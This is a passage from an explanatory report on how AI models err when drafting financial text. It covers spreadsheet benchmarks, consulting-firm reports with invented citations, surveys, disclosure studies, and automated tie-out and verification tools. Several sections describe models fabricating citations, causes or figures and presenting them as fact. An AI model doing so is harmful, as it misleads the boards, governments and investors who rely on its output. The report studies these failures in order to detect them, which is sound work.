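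On the largest file, which covered 152 companies in eight funds, the ten configurations averaged 48.6%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both fell to 55% even in their reasoning modes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82%. So a company can't assume that good results on a short table will carry over to a long one, or that all leading models will decline equally.

Even these scores are generous by the standards of financial reporting, because the marking accepted numbers within 5% of the right answer. In the imaginary company's table, last year's margin of 11.8% is only 4% below this year's 12.3%, so a model could give the wrong year's margin and still be marked correct.

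When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.2 improved from 57.7% to 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 66.7% to 80.2%. Ravnik and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself, because the reasoning modes may also change other settings.

They suggest leaving the calculations to ordinary software. Four of the five best models were right every time when asked for a named company's enterprise value (the value of the whole business, including its debt). A model could therefore extract the figures one company at a time, and a program could add, sort and average them. Asking separately for every cell in a spreadsheet with 100 companies and 15 columns would cost about $100, so they propose one request per row.

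Ravnik and colleagues did not test this system, and they may be too optimistic in expecting it to eliminate the losses on complex questions. The model would first have to identify the funds and columns, and even the top models gave the right number of funds only 83% of the time. If a model uses a program to divide 50,700 by 1,198,400, the program will return 4.23% whether or not those are the right figures. An analyst who sees the code beside the answer may trust the result more, although the code guarantees only that the division is correct.

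### When the summary and the body disagree

A board paper usually states its main figures several times, and a model may recalculate them each time. For example, it may correctly write in the body of the paper that revenue rose 6.9%, but write 6.4% in the summary because it divided the increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's. Neither figure looks odd on its own, and readers used to seeing rounded figures, such as 48 basis points on one page and 50 on another, may overlook the difference.

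The mistake is common enough outside company reports. The abstract of Fin-RATE describes accuracy "dropping by 18.60%" on multi-year questions and by 14.35% on comparisons between companies. The detailed results show the two figures the other way round, and both are percentage points rather than percentages. The models' average score fell from 28.8% on single passages to 10.1% on comparisons between companies, a relative drop of about 65%.

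*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a later paper that tests how well models check financial statements, repeats the error by citing the 18.6% as the drop for questions about change over time. It also reports that the best model in FinSheet-Bench fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex spreadsheets, but the first figure is Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score and the second is the average of all ten configurations on the hardest file. A researcher or director who relies on a summary can pick up mistakes that the body of the document would have corrected.

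A model can also give different answers when asked the same thing twice. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into sets of an original and three close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a set. The top score on that stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

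The exam isn't about finance, and Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models should fail less often on ordinary easy questions. It still shows why one successful trial is weak evidence that a model is ready to write reports. If a model gets each figure right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a report with 40 figures has only a 67% chance of containing no errors.

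### Reading charts

Models sometimes have to read figures from a picture, for example when an analyst pastes in a slide or uploads a scanned report. In Humanity's First Exam, questions that depend on visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These questions included counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them and listing the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

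Kelly and colleagues used everyday images, but reading a chart requires similar skills. The reader has to match a bar's colour to the legend, follow its top across to the axis and notice where the axis starts. If the imaginary company plots its quarterly revenue on an axis that begins at $380 million, this year's bar will be more than five times as tall as last year's, although revenue rose by only 6.9%. A model that judges growth by the height of the bars will greatly overestimate it.

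*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of general vision, had 2,876 items. For 16% of them, none of the eight models first tested gave a correct answer in any of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but it was behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour, which a reader needs to use a chart's legend. These results don't give an error rate for financial charts, but they are a good reason to give the model the numbers behind a chart whenever they exist, so that it doesn't have to read them off the picture.

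### True figures with invented causes

Suppose a company's table shows that revenue rose 6.9%, and a model writes, "Revenue rose 6.9%, driven by higher prices in Europe." The table contains nothing about prices or Europe. In management's discussion of results, a reason often follows the figure, so a model trained on such text is likely to add one. A tie-out won't catch the unsupported explanation, because the 6.9% agrees with the accounts.

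The table supports some explanations, such as that the margin widened because operating income grew by 11.2%, faster than revenue. But if the model adds that "tight cost control" was responsible, it has gone beyond the data, since a change in product mix could have had the same effect. Investors would care about the cause because growth from higher prices may continue next year, while growth from one unusually large order probably won't.

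There is much less evidence on invented causes than on wrong numbers. Zhang and colleagues hid only numbers, and most of Ravnik and colleagues' questions have numbers, dates or names as answers, so a model could do well on both tests and still make up its explanations. Fin-RATE comes closer to testing for invented causes, because its judges looked for unsupported claims of any kind. In 42,500 answers to the questions about several companies, they recorded 22,885 cases of a model attributing something unsupported to a company. That count covers much more than causes and includes the weakest models, and one judge was enough to record a case.

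The Houston and Cadiz example suggests that a model may copy an explanation from elsewhere in the documents instead of making one up. A reviewer who searches the files will then find the explanation, and must notice that it applies to another company. Preparers who write the explanations themselves, as some told the FRC they do, avoid most of this risk if they know why the figure changed.

### What has improved

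In 2023, a test called FinanceBench asked models questions about publicly traded companies. Panda recounts that GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, answered wrongly or declined to answer 81% of the questions, even with a system that searched the companies' filings for it. People still cite that figure, though the model is now three years old.

*Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, from the AI testing firm Vals AI, has newer scores and ranks models on tasks that financial analysts do. Vals AI runs the models as agents, which can take several steps and use tools before answering. These were some of the results on November 19, 2026.

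| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | $4.83 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.6% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | $8.91 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | $0.18 |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.8% | $7.98 |

The best model still fails on about three tasks in ten, and less than seven points separate first place from twentieth. Price is a poor guide to accuracy, since Inkling 2 Small came within two points of the leader for less than a twentieth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, ranked 27th here, so a company can't choose a model for financial work by its general reputation. The overall scores don't separate failures caused by misreading a table from those caused by, say, never finding the right document.

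Models have become much better at answering questions about spreadsheets. On FinSheet-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo, from early 2024, correctly answered 33.6% of the questions it could process, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two years later, got 82.4%. The three best models had their largest lead in sorting companies by earnings, with 79.2% correct compared with 37.5% for all ten configurations. On simple lookups they led by less than five points because most of the other models also did well. Scale errors also seem to have become rare in the strongest models, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in FAITH. Arithmetic errors should now be rare where a model runs code for every calculation, but a model drafting a paragraph in a chat window may not run code unless asked.

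Choosing which figures to compare remains harder. GPT-5 made many more errors when its evidence came from several years or several companies, even though it had all the passages it needed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the newest models in FinSheet-Bench from February 2026, so current models would probably do better on both tests. But the problems with consistency and pictures appeared in models released as recently as this autumn. A model also needs to know that the company restated its accounts to determine whether "last year's revenue" means $386.1 million or $391.4 million, and better arithmetic won't help with that.

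## Known cases and survey evidence

Researchers can test how well a model answers questions about a table, but they rarely see what happens to AI-written text inside a company. Most known cases come from consulting firms, which publish reports with sources that outsiders can check. Most of the errors are false citations, and only a few involve money.

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated July 4, 2025, was part of a contract worth A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. The book did not exist. Deloitte had also cited other nonexistent works and quoted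 a passage that was not in the court judgment it named, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

The department learned of the errors on August 22, when a journalist asked about them. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that some false citations were close to real ones. Deloitte cited a real author, Terry Carney, in the right journal and issue, but with the wrong title. It used the article to support advice on software design, although Carney argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

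Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Near the end of the project, staff gave AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations and asked them to complete and format the citations. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. The client had approved AI only for analysing computer code. A model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing details, as it may when asked to fill every cell of a slide template. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

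Deloitte had to correct its account twice. It first told the client that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list (HCAMag, *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*), but the summary of the court case was also wrong. It then told the finance department that the client knew the cause of the errors. The client replied that nobody had mentioned AI, and Deloitte withdrew the claim on September 12. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that they had reviewed the output as their training required.

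Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or 22% of the fee. The finance department confirmed the sum at a Senate hearing, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Australian Greens, who wanted a full refund. HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner in charge was to leave the firm. Deloitte corrected the report in September 2025, and the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

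Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. Rudge disagrees because the corrected version sometimes replaces one false reference with five or more new ones, which suggests that Deloitte had not based the original claims on any particular source. This objection is weaker for the findings about the software, since Deloitte's job there was to examine the code itself.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. The government published the plan in May 2025. That November, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan contained at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to.

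Deloitte used two of those citations to support claims that paying staff to stay costs less in the long run than recruiting and training new ones, and that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. For the first claim, it cited a cost-effectiveness study attributed to Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and others. MacLeod told the outlet that her team had never done such a study or had the financial data for one. Both claims may still be true, but a government planning its health budget would have had less evidence for them than it thought.

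Deloitte Canada said that AI did not write the plan, but that staff "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The province asked the firm to check its work, and Deloitte admitted the citations were wrong but stood by the plan (Global News, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*).

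The consequences seem to have been mild. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) mentions no refund. The province's accounting watchdog decided it could not investigate because it regulates only Deloitte's accounting firm, and the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company. The health department says the false citations did not affect the forecasting model, which it considers the most valuable part of the work. The province did change its policy on disclosing AI use in government contracts.

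### EY and the US$200 billion

The case most relevant to financial reporting is a 44-page report that EY Canada published in late 2025 on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, such as airline miles. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, exposed the report's errors in May 2026. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that almost all the web addresses in the list of sources were broken or fake, and that more than half of the titles matched no real source. Several statistics also changed meaning from one page to another.

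| Statistic | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| US$200 billion | The value of the whole global market for loyalty points | The value of unredeemed points alone |
| 89% increase in fraud attacks | Since 2019 | From 2018 to 2019 |
| 72% of loyalty programmes reporting theft or fraud | From Paystone, a payment processor | From Forter, a fraud-prevention company |

EY also wrote that customers leave 30% to 50% of points unused. If the whole market is worth US$200 billion, the unused points are worth US$60 billion to US$100 billion. If the unused points alone are worth US$200 billion, the whole market is worth US$400 billion to about US$667 billion. The two versions differ by a factor of at least two, so relying on the wrong one could badly mislead a company deciding how much to spend on protecting unused points.

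EY listed a different false source for each version. The source for the size of the market was a 2023 *Forbes* article that GPTZero could not find, but a real *Forbes* article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". The source for the unredeemed points was a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero found the same report cited in a blog post from six months earlier, which claimed that more than US$200 billion in points sits idle each year.

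EY's authors, or a model they used, probably took both the number and the citation from that post. If so, the US$200 billion figure came from a source and was not, strictly speaking, invented. A reviewer who compared only the values would have seen US$200 billion on both pages and found no error. Comparing the labels as well, as a proper tie-out requires, would have exposed the contradiction even to a reviewer who knew nothing about loyalty schemes.

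A *Canberra Times* article that cited the report appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and GPTZero found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeating false information from the report. GPTZero's account includes no response from EY and no estimate of what the affair cost the firm.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and its article ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker. The article also uses "hallucinated" broadly, for example to describe an article whose web address no longer works, while acknowledging that the publisher may have removed it. The contradictions between the report's pages are better evidence that the report is unreliable, because any reader can check them. They don't prove that AI was responsible, since people also mislabel figures when they copy them in a hurry.

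### KPMG, PwC and Accenture

In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how organisations use AI agents. In June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported complaints from Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, UBS and Britain's National Health Service that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) notes that GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations and blamed AI for the errors. The four organisations' complaints establish that the descriptions were wrong, but not that AI wrote them.

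In July, PwC was found to have published reports in the Middle East with fake footnotes and made-up sources, and one web address ended in "chatgpt.com", according to Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*. The address is fairly direct evidence that somebody used the chatbot for research, though it doesn't show how much of the text the chatbot wrote. PwC had meant the reports to attract consulting work, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). By then, all of the Big Four accounting firms had published reports with such errors.

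In November, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consulting firm Accenture. Fifteen were among the 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy that Accenture's African business produced with IE University in Spain. The other 16 were in two research papers that Accenture employees had posted online, which were not official company publications. Accenture said its review of the agriculture paper had found "human error" and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but it would not explain how it reached that conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper.

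Accenture could be right. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains, despite its headline, that GPTZero's definition also covers real publications with a wrong title, date or author. People made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) describes as many as 15 citations and case studies as fictitious, but the flags alone do not establish that.

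One error in the agriculture paper resembles the mislabelled figures common in tests of models. The paper said that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the study the paper cited was about cocoa farming in Africa.

### From false citations to wrong financial figures

None of these documents is a set of accounts, a board pack or a securities filing, so the cases can't show how often AI puts wrong figures into financial reports. Some of the technology is also old, such as Deloitte Australia's in-house tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Those models make more mistakes than current ones.

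Citation errors also dominate the public record partly because outsiders can easily check citations. Rudge could doubt a book title without seeing Deloitte's files, and a court or an opposing lawyer can look up the cases cited in a legal brief, such as the one the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed. But if a manufacturer's board paper wrongly reports 8% growth in Asia-Pacific, only people with access to the company's records can spot the error. The public would therefore hear mostly about invented book titles even if models invented growth rates just as often.

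GPTZero's methods add to this bias. GPTZero built an automated system that finds public reports from large consulting firms and scans them for false citations, and it decided to publish its findings one report at a time. The steady run of cases in 2026 therefore partly reflects where GPTZero looked and when it published. Outsiders cannot run a similar scan of a company's board papers.

The cases are more useful as evidence about how reports are reviewed. EY credited its report to two partners and a senior manager, and Deloitte's Australian staff had received training on checking AI output against its sources. Both reports still reached the public with errors that someone could have found by looking up a source or comparing two pages. A finance team with the same habits would probably miss a wrong growth rate too, because checking a growth rate takes more work than checking that a cited book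 exists.

### Workiva's survey

Surveys can uncover errors that companies never make public. In August 2026, Workiva published a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in North America, Latin America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, including 847 C-level executives. Twenty-six percent of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members, and 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review.

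Workiva's announcement paraphrases the survey questions and doesn't define "executives", which could mean the 847 people in C-level jobs or the whole sample. The 26% would be about 220 people in the first case and about 590 in the second.

Some press coverage misreported the finding. Respondents were describing what internal audits had found, and several may work for the same company. A single error, whether an invented revenue figure or a wrong date, could be enough for a respondent to answer yes. The finding therefore does not show that a quarter of companies have published wrong figures, or that a quarter of AI output contains errors.

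The survey question also groups boards with outsiders, so most of the 26% could be errors in board papers that no outsider ever saw. A director can question a wrong figure in those papers at the meeting, before anybody acts on it.

The true share could be higher than 26%, because a company that never audits its AI output will find no errors in it, so the least careful companies may report the fewest errors. The share could also be lower, because Workiva has a reason to prefer a vague question that produces a large number. The company sells reporting software, and its finance chief used the announcement to argue that companies need platforms that connect AI to auditable data.

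Workiva sees a disconnect between the executives' confidence and the errors their auditors found. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 10% of that group must be confident in unreviewed output and also know of an error that got through. Someone who has seen one mistake in hundreds of documents might reasonably remain "somewhat" confident. It would be more worrying if executives relied on the tools for figures that nobody checks, but the published results don't show how many do.

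Workiva surveyed 367 institutional investors in North America and the United Kingdom and found that 89% were concerned about the accuracy of AI in corporate disclosures. This figure doesn't show whether any of them had come across an error.

### A story about board presentations

One widely shared story describes the kind of error that a public search for false citations would miss. A team gave Anthropic's Claude access to several data sources and had it write quarterly board presentations. Some of the numbers were wrong but close enough to the real ones that nobody questioned them for months. When someone compared them with the source data, they found discrepancies across several quarters. By then, the company had used the presentations to make strategic decisions.

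The technology site AlgeriaTech tells this story and credits it to Nate B. Jones, an AI commentator who used to work at Amazon. The site doesn't name the company or anyone on the team, and it gives no dates, no examples of the wrong figures and no description of a decision that turned out badly. It says the model made up numbers when it couldn't find the right data, but not how anyone established this. The model might instead have copied genuine figures from the wrong quarter, which would call for a different remedy.

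The story is still believable, since models do sometimes fill in missing figures. But it is second-hand and gives no details that anyone could check, so it should count as an illustration of how such an error might go unnoticed. AlgeriaTech makes the much stronger claim that the same thing is "almost certainly happening right now" in other organisations.

AlgeriaTech cites a February 2026 test in which six AI presentation tools received the same prompt and the best got 44% of its factual claims right. It doesn't say who ran the test. One prompt is a small sample, and writing a presentation from a prompt alone is a different task from writing one with access to a company's data.

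### The US$67.4 billion estimate

Articles about AI errors often say that hallucinations cost businesses US$67.4 billion in 2024. AlgeriaTech calls these losses "documented" and attributes the figure to "industry data aggregated in 2025", but does not say who collected the data, which companies lost money or how the total was calculated. The estimate has no traceable origin or published method, so it is not a reliable measure of the size of the problem.

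Comparison with a known loss also makes it hard to believe that the US$67.4 billion was "documented". Deloitte Australia's refund was worth about US$64,000 at the exchange rate implied by press reports of the contract. It would take about a million such refunds to reach the total. The total could include other costs, such as bad decisions or staff time spent checking AI output, but any figure for those would be an estimate that depends heavily on its assumptions.

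AlgeriaTech also reports, with the same lack of detail, that employees spend 4.3 hours a week verifying AI content, at a cost of US$14,200 a year each, and that 47% of business users have made a major decision based on hallucinated content. The first two figures are consistent with each other, since they imply a labour cost of about US$64 an hour, but that doesn't show that either came from a real measurement. In the same article, AlgeriaTech warns about "zombie statistics", numbers that keep circulating although nobody can trace them to a primary source.

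### Why so few errors become public

An error in a company's report becomes public only if somebody notices it and tells people outside the company. Most companies have little reason to disclose an error when they can simply correct the document. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, found that company filings seldom identify an AI failure even when the public already knows about it.

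The study used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms drawn mostly from the news. It matched 307 of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. It then searched each company's annual and quarterly reports, and the Form 8-K reports that companies file after major events, for the 12 months after each incident.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
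|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A later review moved one incident from the second row to the first, bringing the first row's total to five. To check whether their search had missed any specific disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without one and found none. In 194 of the 278 cases with general language, that language matched either the technology or the type of harm, but not both.

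These incidents are mostly failures of products and services, such as self-driving cars, content moderation and facial recognition, and few if any concern a company's own financial reports. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307. Errors by generative AI make up 57, none of which led to a specific disclosure or a related legal disclosure.

The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have large financial or legal consequences. Zillow, an American property company, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its self-driving car business. A wrong percentage in a board paper would rarely have effects that a company must report in its accounts.

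The study does not show that companies broke the law by leaving out the other incidents. Many may not have been material, and American law imposed no general duty on companies to report AI incidents during the period, although it does require them to report material cyberattacks. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search earnings calls or press releases that companies had not filed with the SEC, so investors may have learned about some incidents from those sources.

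Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found much the same in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents from three databases. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of these. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use the AI Incident Database.

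Both studies start from publicly reported incidents, so neither can estimate how many AI errors in financial reports companies corrected quietly or never found. They also leave out most of the consulting cases. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents involving private companies, and the Big Four are private partnerships that do not file annual reports with the SEC. The board-presentation story would be missing too, because nobody has named the company and the incident can't be matched to it.

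## Automated checks on AI-written figures

EY Canada's loyalty report used the figure US$200 billion to mean different things on two pages. Anyone who compared those pages could have seen this, and software can make that kind of comparison across a whole document in under a minute. Other programs can do the arithmetic in place of the AI model, trace the model's figures back to the accounts, or flag the answers it most likely got wrong. All of these checks miss some errors. Most also flag correct figures, and when nearly everything in a report is right, false alarms can easily outnumber the errors caught.

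### Taking the arithmetic away from the model

The simplest precaution is to have the model write the text and ordinary code do the calculations. *CIFQA* (2026) describes such a system for questions about interest and payouts. The model interprets the question, and Python programs look up the rate, count the days and work out the interest and any tax. The same inputs always produce the same answer.

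The model can still plan the calculation wrongly. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through financial problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned that reasoning into a program, whose results replaced DeepSeek-R1's own. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors, but the pair still got about 12% of the problems wrong.

Microsoft gave similar advice about its own COPILOT function for Excel, which put a language model's answer into a spreadsheet cell. It told users to do calculations with ordinary formulas, find values with Excel's lookup function, and avoid AI output in financial reporting. The function could also return a different answer each time the sheet recalculated. It never got beyond a preview, and Microsoft announced that it would switch the function off on September 14, 2026, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026). Microsoft suggests using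 the Copilot chat pane instead, but users have to paste its answers into the sheet, and the pasted numbers don't update when the accounts change.

### Linking each number to its source

A more thorough design stops the model from typing figures. Asked about the manufacturer's third quarter, the model would write "revenue rose by [growth] to [group revenue, third quarter]", and software would fill in $362.4 million from the consolidated accounts and calculate the 5.0%. If the accountants made a late correction, the figures in the sentence would change too. Linking figures to their source data also helps people check the text. In a user study in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), people took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether a text was correct when its figures had links to the data, and 2.50 minutes when they didn't.

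Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a check in which the model writes a number and attaches the identifier of a record that holds the correct value with its unit, period and subject. Before the text appears on screen, a separate program compares the number with the record. It marks the number as verified if the two match and adds a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The model cannot fake the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because only the separate program can add it.

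The protection the mark gives depends on what counts as a match. Solatorio's rule for rounded figures rounds both numbers and then compares them. If a company sets it to whole percentages, the manufacturer's recorded growth of 5.0% and the model's mistaken 4.8% both become 5%, and the mistake passes as verified. A safer rule allows only the difference that rounding could have caused. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) allows half a unit of the last digit reported, so a growth rate given to one decimal place can be off by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the 4.8% would fail.

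The links also work only if the model uses them. If it leaves out many identifiers, much of the report will have no marks, and readers may start to ignore the marks that do appear. The program compares the number only with the record, so it can miss a figure that the sentence mislabels. If the model writes "European revenue was $362.4 million" and attaches the record for group revenue, the value still matches.

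A company can take the records directly from its ledger, but figures in contracts or old reports must first be extracted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, Agand (2026) uses ordinary code to read the tables, which keeps headings such as "in millions" attached to the numbers below them. A model extracts figures from the prose and must quote the words it relied on. Software then checks that the passage contains the number and at least 30% of the important words in its label.

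The second test is meant to stop "phantom metrics", Agand's term for real numbers under made-up labels. But its 30% threshold is low. The label "European revenue" would pass in a passage that mentions revenue but not Europe, because one of its two words matches. Agand reports that the whole design reduced the hallucination rate to 1.2%, but acknowledges that correct code can still run on wrongly extracted figures.

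### Automated tie-out

Many drafts have no links to sources, so software has to work out where each number came from. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the most detailed published example. The system first searches the company's filings for relevant passages and tables. It then splits the draft into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as plain numbers, comparisons and calculated figures.

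The sentence "third-quarter revenue rose 5.0% to $362.4 million" contains two claims. To check that revenue was $362.4 million, the system extracts the value, unit, period and company, and looks for a table cell that matches all four. To check that revenue rose 5.0%, it picks a formula from a library of 47, finds third-quarter revenue for this year and last year, and redoes the calculation.

The check accepts a difference of 0.5% to allow for rounding. It will catch the mistaken 4.8% if this tolerance is 0.5% of the result, but not if a company sets it to half a percentage point.

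The system labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. It can also rewrite claims that fail, but this is risky, since 4.1% of the rewritten claims in a test contained a new error. In one case, the draft said a margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points, and the system changed this to 1.2 when the correct figure was 1.1. A company can turn off rewriting and have the system only remove or flag failed claims, which seems wiser for anything investors will read.

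Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers by two older OpenAI models, which contained 4,847 claims. It found 90.2% of the unsupported claims (its recall), and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were unsupported (its precision). Redoing the calculations seems to matter a great deal. On 200 calculated figures, FinGround caught all of the errors and a general fact-checking method called FActScore caught 57%, though the two systems also differ in other ways. FinGround did slightly worse on text by models from other companies.

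Small errors are much harder to find. When Guo and colleagues tested 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, recall fell to 71.4%. Most of the misses were percentages off by 0.3 points or less and sums of money off by up to 2%. The manufacturer's 4.8% is an error of this kind. With only 50 claims, the true recall could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%.

Tighter limits on how far a number may differ from its source raised the share of these near misses that the system caught to 89%. But they also added 8.3 percentage points to the false positive rate, the share of correct claims wrongly flagged. Many correct figures in reports are approximate. If the accounts show $362.4 million, a strict check may flag "about $360 million". Words such as "approximately" already accounted for about half of FinGround's false alarms, and another 31% came from restated figures, where the old and new values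 both appear in the filings.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a person must verify every number wherever a small error would have material consequences. For an earnings release, that would cover most of the document.

Companies' XBRL tags make a stricter check possible. The system by Hall and colleagues takes each value from the tagged facts in a filing, where the concept, period and unit are explicit. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer it is checking. It then accepts or rejects the answer, or gives no verdict if it can't establish the facts or the formula.

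The test had 600 questions about the filings of 28 American companies. When the model Qwen3-30B answered them, the system accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted only 166 of the correct answers, along with 87 wrong ones.

The system's strictness leads it to reject some correct answers. Hall and colleagues report that 92.2% of its decisions were right. Since it accepted no wrong answers, the other 7.8%, or about 47 of the 600, must be correct answers that it rejected. The test also suited the method, because the researchers built the questions from calculations that the companies had already declared in their filings. A board pack normally has no XBRL tags, and companies often publish the earnings release before the tagged filing is ready. To use the method earlier, a company would have to label its own accounts just as carefully.

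### Does the document agree with itself?

Some errors can be found without an outside source because two parts of the same document contradict each other, as when a board paper's summary gives growth of 6.4% and the body gives 6.9%.

In *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that over 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents appear more than once. Software can easily compare two numbers, but it first has to identify which ones should be equal. A long filing contains thousands of numbers and therefore millions of possible pairs. Pang and colleagues use a small model to discard nearly all of these pairs and a larger one to classify the rest. They hide the numbers from the larger model, so it has to use the labels and layout to determine whether two cells mean the same thing.

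On Chinese prospectuses, audit reports and annual reports, the system found 87% to 92% of the true pairs, depending on the type of document. It took about 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards, while people typically need tens of hours. The rates measure how well it matches cells, not how many errors it finds, but it will miss any inconsistency in a pair it doesn't match. It compares only tables with tables, so catching the 6.4% in a written summary requires a system that matches text with tables, such as the one for German reports in *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022).

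Automated checks can also use accounting rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and that closing cash on the cash flow statement must equal cash on the balance sheet. Panda tested how well such rules detect errors with FinVerBench, which uses the annual statements of 43 S&P 500 companies. Panda changed one figure at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%, and ran a conventional program that checks 15 relationships between figures.

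The program found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of those in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. The size of an error made almost no difference, because detection depended on whether the program checked the relationship involved. Allowing differences of up to 1%, as a company might to allow for rounding, cut the share of errors it found to 38.6%.

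The program raised no false alarms, but Panda had chosen rules that hold exactly in the correct statements. When he extended it to 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the added rules were true only if the statements showed every item. One, for example, compared capital expenditure with total cash from investing, which also includes items such as acquisitions.

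A language model might do better, because it could recognise that a total includes items the page doesn't show. Panda tested 14 models on a smaller set of 105 examples, 43 of them correct and 62 with an error. The table shows some of the results.

| Checker | Errors found | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program, 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
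| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as errors, and seven of those flagged all of them. These models did no better than a program that labels every statement an error.

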